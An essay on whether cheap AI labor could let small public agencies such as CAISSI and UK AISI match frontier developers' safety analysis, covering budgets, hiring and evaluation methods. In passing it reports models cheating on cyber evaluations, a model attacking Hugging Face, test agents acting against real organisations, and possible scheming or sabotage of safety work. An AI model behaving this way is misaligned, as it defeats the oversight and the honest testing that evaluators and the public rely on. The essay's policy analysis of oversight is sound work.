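# Can cheap AI labor let small public agencies match frontier developers' analysis?

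## The staffing gap between public agencies and frontier developers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. They also do most of the work of finding out what the models can do and how dangerous they are. Several governments have set up agencies to check the results by testing, studying or regulating the models, though only some of these agencies have legal powers. The agencies are small, and the main American one runs on about $10 million a year. One hopeful proposal is that a small agency could use AI models to match the companies' analysis, since models can now do a good deal of technical work at prices it can afford. The agency would need to reach conclusions good enough to confirm or contest a company's own, without repeating everything the company does.

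### What the developers' analysis consists of

Most of the analysis relies on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Some consist of hundreds of questions that a program scores. In others, the model works through a long task alone, using tools and a computer. For example, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested seven models on two simulated computer networks to see how far each could get in an attack. This is one of dozens of exercises in UK AISI's running list of its work.

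A model may score low because it is weak or because the test was badly run. Evaluators therefore spend much of their effort on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its full ability through better prompts, better tools and more computing time. When UK AISI raised the cap on how much computing its test agents could use, the measured capability changed, and so did the apparent speed of progress at the frontier. Elicitation costs money, and an evaluator who cannot afford the larger runs is likely to underrate the model.

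High scores need checking too. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score alone does not show whether a model solved a task or found a way round it, so someone has to read the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did during the test. Evaluators often sum up many such tests as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. On UK AISI's narrow set of cyber tasks, the time horizon has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up.

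Developers publish part of this work. A system card, which some companies call a model card, comes out with a new model and describes its test results and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer states how dangerous it thinks its models are and argues that the risk is acceptable. After something goes wrong, an incident review reconstructs what the model did and why. OpenAI had reason to write one in July 2026, when it disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools.

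Public agencies have incidents too. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute disclosed the incident and followed up in October by examining why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that others rely on.

### Who does this work in government

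The Commerce Department created the American agency as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). By the autumn of 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It cannot compel anyone to submit a model, and review is voluntary under the governing executive order (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

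Its duties are nonetheless broad. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the administration's AI Action Plan gave the center seventeen tasks, including national security evaluations, voluntary standards and analysis of foreign competition. Of its six teams, one studies the security of AI agents, one covers chemistry and biology, one covers hacking, and one assesses frontier models in general, including those not yet released. Another measures how AI performs in real use, and the last manages the center's agreements with companies and universities.

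Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

UK AISI is much larger than CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke dated 8 November, puts CAISSI's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISSI's. The loan probably explains the difference, since eight times $10 million and six times $15 million both imply a British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

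The British institute has also grown. Its technical team had a little over 30 people in May 2024. According to the 2025 to 2026 annual report from DSIT, the British technology ministry, the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. UK AISI says that its leaders include people who ran teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. NIST describes CAISI's teams only as small. If Transformer is right that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, the American center employs dozens of people.

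The difference in size shows in the developers' own documents. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none from CAISSI. This is weak evidence about ability, because CAISSI may have reported findings privately, and Transformer also describes CAISSI's staff as widely thought to be among the strongest technical people in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. The American shortage seems to be more about the number of staff than their quality.

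Other public bodies have a firmer legal basis. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the parts of the European Union's AI Act that bind developers of general-purpose models. In the United States, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with an agreement that the state's Department of Financial Services would house a new office to oversee frontier developers. Such legal powers can oblige a company to hand over documents, but the office still needs people who can tell whether the documents are accurate.

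### CAISSI's money for 2027

Congress has not settled CAISSI's funding for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. A House bill would give NIST, CAISSI's parent body, around $1 billion, $160 million less than in 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) records a vote of 32 to 28 for the bill on 13 May. The cut need not fall on CAISSI, which accounts for about one percent of the $1 billion.

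In April, however, a coalition of 26 companies, universities and advocacy groups asked the House for more funding in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill that would write CAISSI into law and authorize $20 million a year. The House science committee advanced it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the real need is closer to $100 million, and he offered an amendment for that amount before withdrawing it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a ceiling that the House Appropriations Committee imposes on such bills. Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to provide the $20 million through an appropriations bill.

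No such bill had passed by the end of November. A stopgap law keeps the government open until 11 December, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a Republican senator who expects another stopgap to last until February or March. Stopgaps generally hold agencies at existing funding levels, so CAISSI's funding will most likely stay the same over the next few months.

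### Staff and pay on each side

Counts of the developers' safety staff are rough. LawAI, a legal research institute, interviewed practitioners for its report *Building AI Surge Capacity* and concluded that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers who work directly on alignment, safety and security. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would also be a few hundred people.

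UK AISI's hundred-odd technical staff are not negligible next to those numbers, but headcount understates the agency's disadvantage. A developer's safety researchers study their own company's models and can talk directly to the engineers who trained them. An agency has to cover every developer from outside, with whatever access each company grants. CAISI has the same job with perhaps a third of UK AISI's technical staff.

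Pay is the usual explanation for the shortage. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing and evaluation could easily earn more in the private sector. LawAI calls the disparity stark and judges that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive for federal budgets and probably impossible under current legal pay ceilings.

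If CAISI hired as many technical staff as UK AISI has, its $10 million appropriation would come to less than $100,000 per person, which would have to cover computing and offices as well as wages.

### Departures and changes of director

CAISI has also had trouble keeping the people it finds. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had recently worked as a researcher at the frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but he was out within days. Mitchell reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Neither account attributes his departure to pay.

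His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after about three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a department official described the appointment as interim from the start, and officials expected to name a successor within weeks. They had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still acting head, that other staff had left, and that the center had stopped publishing its research.

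In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some observers think the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, while others fear for its independence. The effect on staffing is clearer, because the center has only a few dozen people. Three senior officials hold a sizable share of its experience, and advising the White House would leave them less time to run evaluations.

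### Why hiring has not closed the gap

UK AISI's growth shows that a government with money and some patience can hire good evaluators. In the United States, the budget is the first obstacle. At the end of September 2026, all six of CAISI's teams were marked as not hiring. NIST gave no reason, but an appropriation that has stayed flat for three years leaves little money for new posts.

Even with more money, agencies would face slow and restrictive hiring processes. LawAI studied how quickly the federal government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis, which is harder than ordinary recruitment, though many of the barriers it found apply to both. Even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months, and each has a limitation. One lets the government share the cost of a temporary assignment with the expert's employer, but it excludes for-profit companies, where much of the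 expertise is. Another is open to people from those companies but bars them from work that regular employees already do. A third allows a wider range of work but doesn't provide for cost sharing.

Security clearances are a further obstacle to hiring. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. Many of the relevant clearances are open only to US citizens, which rules out a significant portion of the AI experts living in the country. CAISSI requires all its employees to be US citizens, whether or not they need a clearance, and asks them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Past drug use can also disqualify candidates or discourage them from applying.

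Researchers at frontier developers often hold shares or options in their employer, and federal conflict-of-interest rules may require them to sell before they can work on questions that affect the company. The rules are meant to keep evaluators from having a stake in the result, but they most affect the people who know the newest models best. For someone considering a year or two in government, roughly the "tours of duty" that Kratsios has in mind, giving up the equity may cost more than the difference in salary.

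Hiring delays are particularly damaging in this field because knowledge goes out of date. LawAI observes that people working at the technological frontier usually have the most current expertise. A specialist who leaves a developer and waits a year for a clearance will start work on models a generation or more beyond the ones they knew, and will have lost daily contact with the people building the next generation. An agency has to recruit such specialists continually just to keep its team's knowledge current, and CAISSI is not recruiting at all.

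Few of these obstacles apply to AI models, since an agency does not have to offer them salaries or stock options. An agency can buy model labor, which is technical or analytic work that models do and the buyer pays for by use. It can buy more in the weeks before a major release and less afterward. Can models do the work of the people the agencies cannot hire?

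## The argument, premise by premise

The argument that cheap AI labor can let small public agencies match frontier developers' analysis has six premises. It is reconstructed here from the work of several authors, none of whom has made the whole argument.

1. Agencies fall short of frontier developers mainly because they lack technical labor.
2. Much of the analysis that matters is labor-bound, meaning that its amount or quality would rise roughly in step with the number of qualified staff if all else stayed fixed.
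3. AI models can do that labor to the standard the analysis needs.
4. An agency can afford enough of it.
5. A small staff can direct the models and check their work.
6. The agency has, or can get, the models, data and authority that the work needs.

If all six premises hold, a small agency can match a frontier developer's analysis. Under premises 1 and 2, the agencies' weakness comes from a lack of labor. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are about whether models can supply that labor, and premise 6 covers everything else an agency needs.

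### Other plans for AI in government

In the six-premise argument, models prepare the analysis and officials still decide what to do about a developer. This is easy to confuse with plans to let models make official decisions, such as who gets a permit or a benefit, where the worry is whether anyone can hold the deciding system to account. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends that agencies using AI build the capacity to evaluate their own systems, with outside government auditors as a supplement. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces officials, nobody will remain to refuse an unlawful order. The difference between the argument and these plans would shrink if officials signed whatever the models produced, which is one reason for premise 5.

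Governments also hope to speed up public services. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan, the UK government hopes AI will bring economic growth, improve health care and education, and make it easier for citizens to deal with the state. A benefits office that answers letters twice as fast has met its goal, but an evaluator that writes twice as many reports may still be unable to tell whether a company's safety claim is true.

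A third use of AI is to help companies comply with regulation. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will take over much of the work that rules impose on firms, such as running evaluations, compiling transparency reports and disclosing incidents. It mainly proposes that some rules take effect only once tools have made compliance cheap enough. Such automation lowers the cost of being regulated, but it doesn't make a regulator better at judging what it receives. It may add to the regulator's work, since companies that can produce reports cheaply will probably produce more of them. The paper treats automation inside the regulator as a separate complement to automation inside the firm.

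### What counts as matching

An agency matches a developer on a claim if it can confirm or contest the claim on grounds it has examined for itself. The grounds must give whoever is deciding what to do about the model good reason to be more or less confident in the claim, and they must be available in time for the decision. An agency can therefore match a developer on some claims in a risk report but not others.

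Nuclear regulators have worked in roughly this way for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) maintains its own computer codes for simulating fuel, coolant and severe accidents, according to the NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations*, and its staff can use them to check the safety analyses that companies submit. The NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016) tells reviewers to check only a sample of the applicant's cases and to understand the applicant's assumptions before running any calculations. It also warns them against basing a finding on their own calculation alone. If their result differs significantly from the applicant's, they have to ask the applicant to explain the discrepancy on the record. The NRC's check therefore depends on the company having to answer, and an agency that relies on voluntary cooperation can't count on that.

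An agency that reruns a developer's test with the same settings and gets the same score has confirmed only the score. Developers usually want to show something broader, for instance that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack. If the developer's elicitation was poor, an exact repeat will be poor in the same way, and both parties will underrate the model. The agency matches the developer on the broader claim only if the conclusion still holds under better elicitation.

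An agency that runs no tests can still match the developer on a claim by finding one decisive flaw in the developer's reasoning, perhaps with a few days' work. The flaw shows that the developer's argument fails, but not that the model is dangerous. Finding a flaw is enough to contest a claim, while finding none confirms the claim only to the extent that the search was good.

Outside reviewers can confirm one claim in a developer's report and contest another. METR, a nonprofit that tests models and reviews developers' safety arguments, did this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

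An agency that reaches the right answer six months late is the hardest case to classify. It has not matched the developer on whether to release the model, because the developer released it months earlier. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, since companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want every finding to state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Some claims last longer, including those about how a company governs itself or sets its thresholds. METR published its review in November, nearly four months after the date it assessed, which was too late to affect the release of the July models but early enough to affect how Anthropic judges their successors.

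It also matters who can see the evidence behind an analysis. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to the company's private data and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers of the public version have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. A government agency could be similarly unable to show the public its evidence and still match the developer for practical purposes, provided the officials making the decision can read the full version.

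### How much the conclusion promises

The weakest version of the conclusion is that an agency with models does more than it did before. This is almost certainly true, because any useful tool would have that effect. But the agency could still fall further behind, because developers use models too. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) lists early access to the best models among the advantages that may help companies pull further ahead of the US government.

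A more interesting version of the claim is that the agency matches developers on specific analyses that it picks in advance. Candidates from CAISI's work, as listed by NIST, include comparisons of American and foreign systems, accurate comparisons of cost efficiency, and ways to measure partial progress on tasks that models cannot yet finish. An agency can concentrate on a few such questions, while a developer has to attend to all of them and run a business. This version is also easy to test, since someone can compare the agency's answer with the developer's and check which is more accurate.

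The most ambitious version is that the agency matches developers overall, on any claim that bears on how dangerous their models are. That includes claims about models a company uses only internally, its security against theft, and whether its monitoring would catch a model misbehaving. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the top level, they could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two highest levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible, even for private auditors with deep access. Matching developers overall would require something close to those levels, so more labor alone could not achieve it today.

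Evidence for the weakest version gives little support to the others. For example, an agency that doubles its output of evaluations may still have no view on the claim a minister needs to know about.

### What fails without each premise

If premise 1 is false, the agency's problem is something other than a lack of labor. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan call for a budget of at least $84 million a year for the American center, and their organization, the Institute for Progress (IFP), has recommended a staff of 184. Yet they consider the center's autonomy and how it works with companies more important than its size. They want it to have a direct line to a senior official and to place its own staff inside frontier developers. If they are right, an agency that gained only labor would write better reports, but the same few people would read them.

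Premise 2 could fail even if agencies are badly understaffed, because some analysis requires more than desk work. A long agent test needs computing time, a biology experiment needs a laboratory, and a study that follows users for six months can't be finished sooner. An agency with plenty of labor could finish the reading and coding but would still have to wait for these. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* makes the same point about firms, whose AI agents could not do physical work or shorten a waiting period fixed by law.

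Premise 3 requires that models can do the work to the needed standard. If they can't, the agency may end up worse off than before, because a badly designed evaluation tends to make a dangerous model look weak, and publishing more of them gives more false reassurance. Less obviously, the premise also fails if models make each expert more valuable instead of substituting for experts. Developers, with their hundreds of experts, would then gain more from the same models than an agency with a few dozen. Carlsmith, a philosopher who favors using AI labor for safety work of this kind, writes that it can fully replace human labor "in the limit (including: the limit of trust)", but agencies have to work well short of that limit.

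Premise 4 is about quantity. Model labor that is cheap by the hour may still cost too much in the amounts required, particularly if the tests grow longer as the models improve. IFP estimated that doing everything the government has asked of the American center would cost up to $84 million, including staff, contractors and computing, which is more than eight times the center's appropriation. Model labor would have to make up most of the difference, but it can't replace the spending on computing, because it uses computing itself.

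Premise 5 is needed because directing and checking the models takes staff time. Suppose it takes half an hour for each hour of staff work the models replace. The staff can then at most double their output, however cheap the models are. Any further output is left unread or released unchecked. Having models check one another helps only if the staff have good reason to trust the checkers.

Without premise 6, the agency has capable, affordable and well-supervised labor but too little for it to work on. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that oversight of this industry should combine strong powers to gather information with discretion to act on it. Labor can't substitute for either. Even the NRC, with its own codes and decades of practice, needs measurements to validate its simulations, so it has been working with the Energy Department and fuel vendors to get data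 on new kinds of reactor fuel. AI agencies also need access both to the models they are testing and to models good enough to do the testing, and the same few companies may supply both.

### A thousand free analysts

Suppose CAISI gained a thousand competent, honest analysts who worked for free, while its budget, legal powers and agreements with companies stayed the same. Premises 3 and 4 would then be true by stipulation, at least for the labor itself, so anything that still went wrong would have to have another cause.

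The center's work would improve a great deal within weeks, because the analysts could go through every system card and risk report line by line, read transcripts that nobody had found time for, and write new evaluations to replace those that had become too easy for models. The center could probably match any developer on claims that rest on public evidence about released models.

The analysts would also need computing, information and people to review their work. If the center spent its entire $10 million appropriation on their computing, leaving nothing for its existing staff, each analyst would have $10,000 a year. Those assigned to unreleased models could study only what companies had agreed to share, and those assigned to a developer's internal use of its own models might have almost nothing to read. With twenty or thirty new analysts for each existing employee, findings would wait for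 approval by someone able to defend them to a company or a congressional committee.

The last problem would ease, since human analysts can learn the center's work and then supervise each other. But a thousand copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so one copy's mistake may get past all the others.

Better access alone would also fall short. If an agency kept its current staff but received every developer's models, test logs and internal documents, a few dozen people could not get through the material as fast as the developers produced it. Labor and access are complements, so each is more useful to an agency that has the other. Adding AI labor soon stops helping when access is poor, and an agency that gains better access will need far more labor than it did before.

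### The argument from asymmetry

A public agency overseeing a developer has a different job from the developer's. The developer has to build a model, test it and write the argument that it is safe. The agency starts with the finished model and the written argument, and only has to find out whether the argument is right. If checking takes much less labor than producing, the agency can be much smaller than the developer and still match its analysis, and AI labor has less of a shortfall to make up.

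Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Wei adds that preparation can make checking even easier, as when a teacher has an answer key or a programmer has a good set of test cases. An agency could prepare materials like these once and use them on every developer. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, claims that checking is also easier than producing in academic research, including research on making AI systems safe.

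The asymmetry is greatest when a developer makes a sweeping claim, because one counterexample can undermine it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a published safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The company reasoned that a model would need to be as good at stealth as the most skilled humans to do such harm, partly because ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm. From the public record, the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without anyone needing stealth. The outage was an accident, so it doesn't show that a scheming model would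 succeed, but it does undercut the premise about oversight. The whole review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work.

A sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a risk report is more like an essay. The number of developers also matters. If checking takes a tenth of the labor of producing, an agency that oversees five companies of similar size still needs half as many staff as one of them.

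The more serious limit is that reviewers can miss what a developer leaves out. They can check each statement in a document, but to notice a missing danger they need an independent idea of what the document should contain. Forming that idea can take as much work as the original analysis. The published safety case that Barrett and colleagues reviewed lacked a description of the whole system, an analysis of the ways it could cause harm, and an assessment of how rigorous the case needed to be, so they spent part of their time producing their own versions. They write that in closer contact with the company they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. An agency with the power to request that material could leave this work to the developer.

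That works for omissions the agency can recognize, but not for results that only the developer knows about. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of that report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working solely from Anthropic's internal version. Reviewers in that position can judge whether an argument is coherent, but they are unlikely to find evidence the company left out of the document. If a developer runs twenty tests and reports only the twelve with comforting results, an agency could study those twelve for a year without learning about the other eight. It could design and run a full set of tests itself, at roughly the developer's original cost, or it could get the complete test log and count the entries.

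## Who makes the argument, and who draws a different conclusion

No one, including the agencies and the developers, seems to have defended all six premises together in print. An agency that wants a larger budget has an obvious reason not to tell its legislature that cheap models would be enough. Four writers defend parts of the argument. Two of them also want more human experts in government, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can replace experts. But both were writing in early 2025, so their requests are weak evidence about what the models of late 2026 can do.

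Other writers agree that agencies are short of experts but would solve the problem differently. Some would give the work to private evaluators, and others would pay for more public staff or keep outside specialists on call.

### Writers who want government to use AI

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob gives three reasons why the US government should adopt AI soon. It will need the technology to deal with dangers that AI creates. Democratic institutions will lose influence to companies and other groups that use AI better. And a government that puts off adoption will probably rush it after some crisis, when it has less time to test anything. Vaintrob's list of possible uses includes a securities regulator scanning for market manipulation and NIST "rapidly testing new AI systems", but it gives the NIST example only one line and doesn't say how good the tests would be.

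Vaintrob agrees that government lacks technical talent, but also blames slow procurement, outdated computer systems, legal requirements and weak incentives for officials to try something new. Those obstacles would also slow down an agency that wanted to buy AI labor. For the talent shortage, Vaintrob recommends better pay and faster hiring because, even with AI, government still needs skilled people to build AI tools, avoid overpaying for them and test AI systems independently.

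The aim, also modest, is to help democratic oversight keep up with the technology. Vaintrob also warns that government may come to depend on the companies that supply its models. The fallback, in case government stays weak, is to build up private auditors that could act in its place and to form standby teams of experts for emergencies.

Carlsmith goes furthest in describing what models could eventually do. In a 2025 essay on using AI to make AI safer, Carlsmith suggests that models could design and run evaluations and help write and assess safety cases. They could also make forecasts, which are easy to score once events have happened. For enforcement, they could help develop inspection tools that protect a company's secrets. Carlsmith wants all this mainly because developers will soon apply enormous amounts of AI labor to making models more capable. If safety work still depends on human labor,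 it will probably fall behind quickly unless developers hold back.

An agency that read every risk report by hand would be in a similar position. But Carlsmith is writing about civilization as a whole, and a developer that used its own models to assess its own risks would fit the argument as well as a public body would.

Carlsmith hopes for a period in which models are capable enough to help a great deal but still unable to overpower humanity. Carlsmith isn't sure that such a period will do much good or last long. People may fail to elicit the models' useful abilities, or the models may sabotage safety work while doing other work properly.

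Some people reject the strategy outright because they think AI labor will be unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment (getting models to pursue what people intend). According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, also doubt that ordinary human researchers can make that progress. If these critics are right, an agency might still use models to write code and summarize documents, but it couldn't rely on them to judge whether another model is secretly hostile.

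In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, asked what regulators should do if training ever-larger models on ever more data stopped driving progress. Many more companies might then reach the frontier by different routes, leaving regulators with too many models to cover. Caputo suggested that automated evaluations that are easy to run on new systems could limit the cost of evaluation, "if the automated evaluations were of sufficient quality". Regulators could even offer them free in exchange for a safety accreditation, which a company could use to attract customers or lower its insurance costs.

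This is a plan for covering many models cheaply. An agency that wants to contest a large developer's risk report needs to study a few models in depth, and Caputo expects automation to help less with that. Caputo thinks much of the most advanced evaluation work will always happen inside the leading companies. Government should therefore build enough skill to audit that work, by gathering technical expertise and testing each step between what a model can do and the harm that might follow. This is close to matching a developer's analysis without repeating all its work, but Caputo relies on public expertise to do it.

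Caputo states the need for AI more directly in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Caputo argues that companies have tools their regulators cannot match, and that an agency cannot oversee a company effectively if it doesn't understand how the company operates. Advanced AI threatens to widen the gap. Meanwhile, the US government is cutting its expert staff, even as its agencies report more than 3,600 uses of AI.

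Caputo expects AI to help most with routine decisions, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a disability benefit. Technical rules that depend on disputed science are harder. Models can summarize the evidence and identify the assumptions behind a conclusion, but they can't remove the scientific uncertainty. Caputo wants them to make expert judgment easier to audit, not to replace it. Assessing a developer's risk report is much closer to writing a technical rule than to deciding a benefit claim.

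The boldest proposal in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* is that courts and Congress could question a model about an agency's decision, which would give them enough cheap expertise to judge at least some of the substance themselves. This resembles the argument about small agencies, since a body with few specialists would use AI to check one with many. The important difference is that a court reviewing an agency starts from a record the law requires the agency to compile, whereas an agency reviewing a developer often has only what the developer chose to hand over.

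Broughel (2026), an economist, replied to another of Caputo's essays on AI in government in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*. He argues that if agencies' incentives stay the same, more capacity may improve how their justifications look without improving their decisions. In a note published with the reply, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives to use AI well. The objection also applies to testing agencies. An agency that is reluctant to contradict a powerful company will probably still be reluctant when it can write longer reports, and if so, more labor won't solve its main problem.

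In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, proposed giving frontier AI to the legislature, the courts and investigative journalists, as well as the executive branch. She worries that a small group with vast AI workforces could get around the checks on its power, which evolved over centuries to work at human speed. Her proposal is meant to keep those checks working, and she doesn't claim that a legislator with a good model could analyze a frontier system as well as its developer.

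One of Hadshar's reasons for worry is that AI makes it easier to turn money into work. At present, even a billionaire has trouble doing this, because people have particular skills and refuse some jobs, and organizations become unwieldy beyond a certain size. AI removes most of these limits, since anyone with money and computing power can make more copies of an AI worker. An agency that cannot hire would benefit, but a developer has far more money to spend on AI labor. To counter this, Hadshar favors wider access to computing and more openness from companies about their models' capabilities.

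None of the four estimates how much model labor a particular agency would need or how many hours its staff would spend checking the results. They give reasons to want the argument to be true and some reasons to think models could do the work. The claims that a small agency could afford the labor and keep control of it need other evidence.

### Giving the work to private evaluators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, starts from nearly the same premise as the optimists, that governing AI will require using it aggressively and creatively, just as nobody could govern the internet without using it. But Ball argues that government agencies are slow to adopt technology, for cultural, bureaucratic and legal reasons. Even if they modernized their data systems and moved to cloud computing, they would be unlikely to lead in using newer tools.

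Ball would let government license several competing private bodies. A developer could choose one to oversee it and check that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would get protection from tort lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Competition is meant to encourage better methods, and government would supervise the private bodies to keep them from competing by lowering their standards.

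Ball does not count hiring among government's special handicaps. Experts are hard for anyone to recruit, and Ball thought in 2025 that the American and British institutes had hired well despite low pay and slow procedures. Funding is a larger concern. Limits on the sale of advanced chips often win support from both parties, yet Congress has underfunded the Commerce Department office that enforces them, and the office still uses outdated computer systems. Ball expects that a public AI regulator could be neglected in the same way, while philanthropists would fund a private one.

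The American center's flat budget fits this prediction, but UK AISI's growth doesn't. Cheap model labor would make tight budgets matter less in Ball's argument and slow adoption matter more, because the agency's output would depend on how soon it could buy each new model and put it to work.

The remaining difficulty is that developers may not trust a public agency with sensitive safety information. They need a go-between to share it, because sharing it directly with one another could raise antitrust problems, but they may fear that a public regulator, or another agency with access to its files, would use it against them. Ball thinks a neutral private body is better placed to receive it. If so, a public agency could still have less information to analyze than a private evaluator, even if the agency had much better models.

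Anton Leicht, writing in September 2026, also favors outside evaluators but wants government to secure their access. The evaluators would investigate incidents and keep a few people permanently inside each frontier developer to read internal messages, look through logs and talk to executives. A permanent presence matters because developers can make dangerous training decisions long before they release a model. An agency that waited for the finished model would be too late, however quickly its own AI could run the tests.

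Leicht's first reason for using third parties is that government lacks the expertise. Leicht thinks CAISI has talented people but that the politics of the Commerce Department hold it back. The other reasons would still apply even if models supplied all the missing labor. Several departments are fighting over AI policy, and any capacity one builds may go to waste if another wins. Evaluators such as METR already have a working relationship with the developers' safety teams, whose members might stop talking if officials joined the conversation. Leicht also finds it too intrusive for government to place its own people inside private companies.

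That familiarity is also a weakness, because evaluators who know a company's staff well may judge the company too leniently. Leicht suggests rotating evaluators and creating more evaluation groups, since only METR now comes close to doing the whole job. The government would still need some expertise of its own to oversee the evaluators. Leicht calls this an open problem, though "a bit easier" than overseeing frontier training directly. Overseeing evaluators does seem easier, because they write findings for the government to read and have less reason than a developer to hide what they know.

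In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues develop the idea into a system of private audits because they don't want to rely entirely on governments having the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. Nearly fifty people contributed, including Ball and several members of METR and Apollo Research, who might do such audits themselves. The contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the paper.

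Private auditors would use AI labor too. Brundage and colleagues want them to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so that they can monitor systems continuously, and suggest that AI could summarize or analyze material too sensitive for a company to share directly. Cheap AI labor alone is therefore no reason to prefer a small public agency, since a private auditor could get the same savings, perhaps sooner if Ball is right about how slowly governments adopt technology.

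A company that pays its auditor can put pressure on it, so Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with government having the final say on the nonprofit's standards. Someone in government would then have to be able to judge whether those standards were good. A small agency could do this by using models to recheck a sample of each auditor's work, much as the NRC checks a sample of an applicant's calculations. That would be easier than auditing every developer from scratch.

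### Paying for more public capacity

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that government needs more expertise and authority of its own. They want it to put off heavy regulation while preparing to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the dangers are obvious may act too late. In the meantime, they would have it require reports from developers, protect employees who disclose risks, test models before release and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly.

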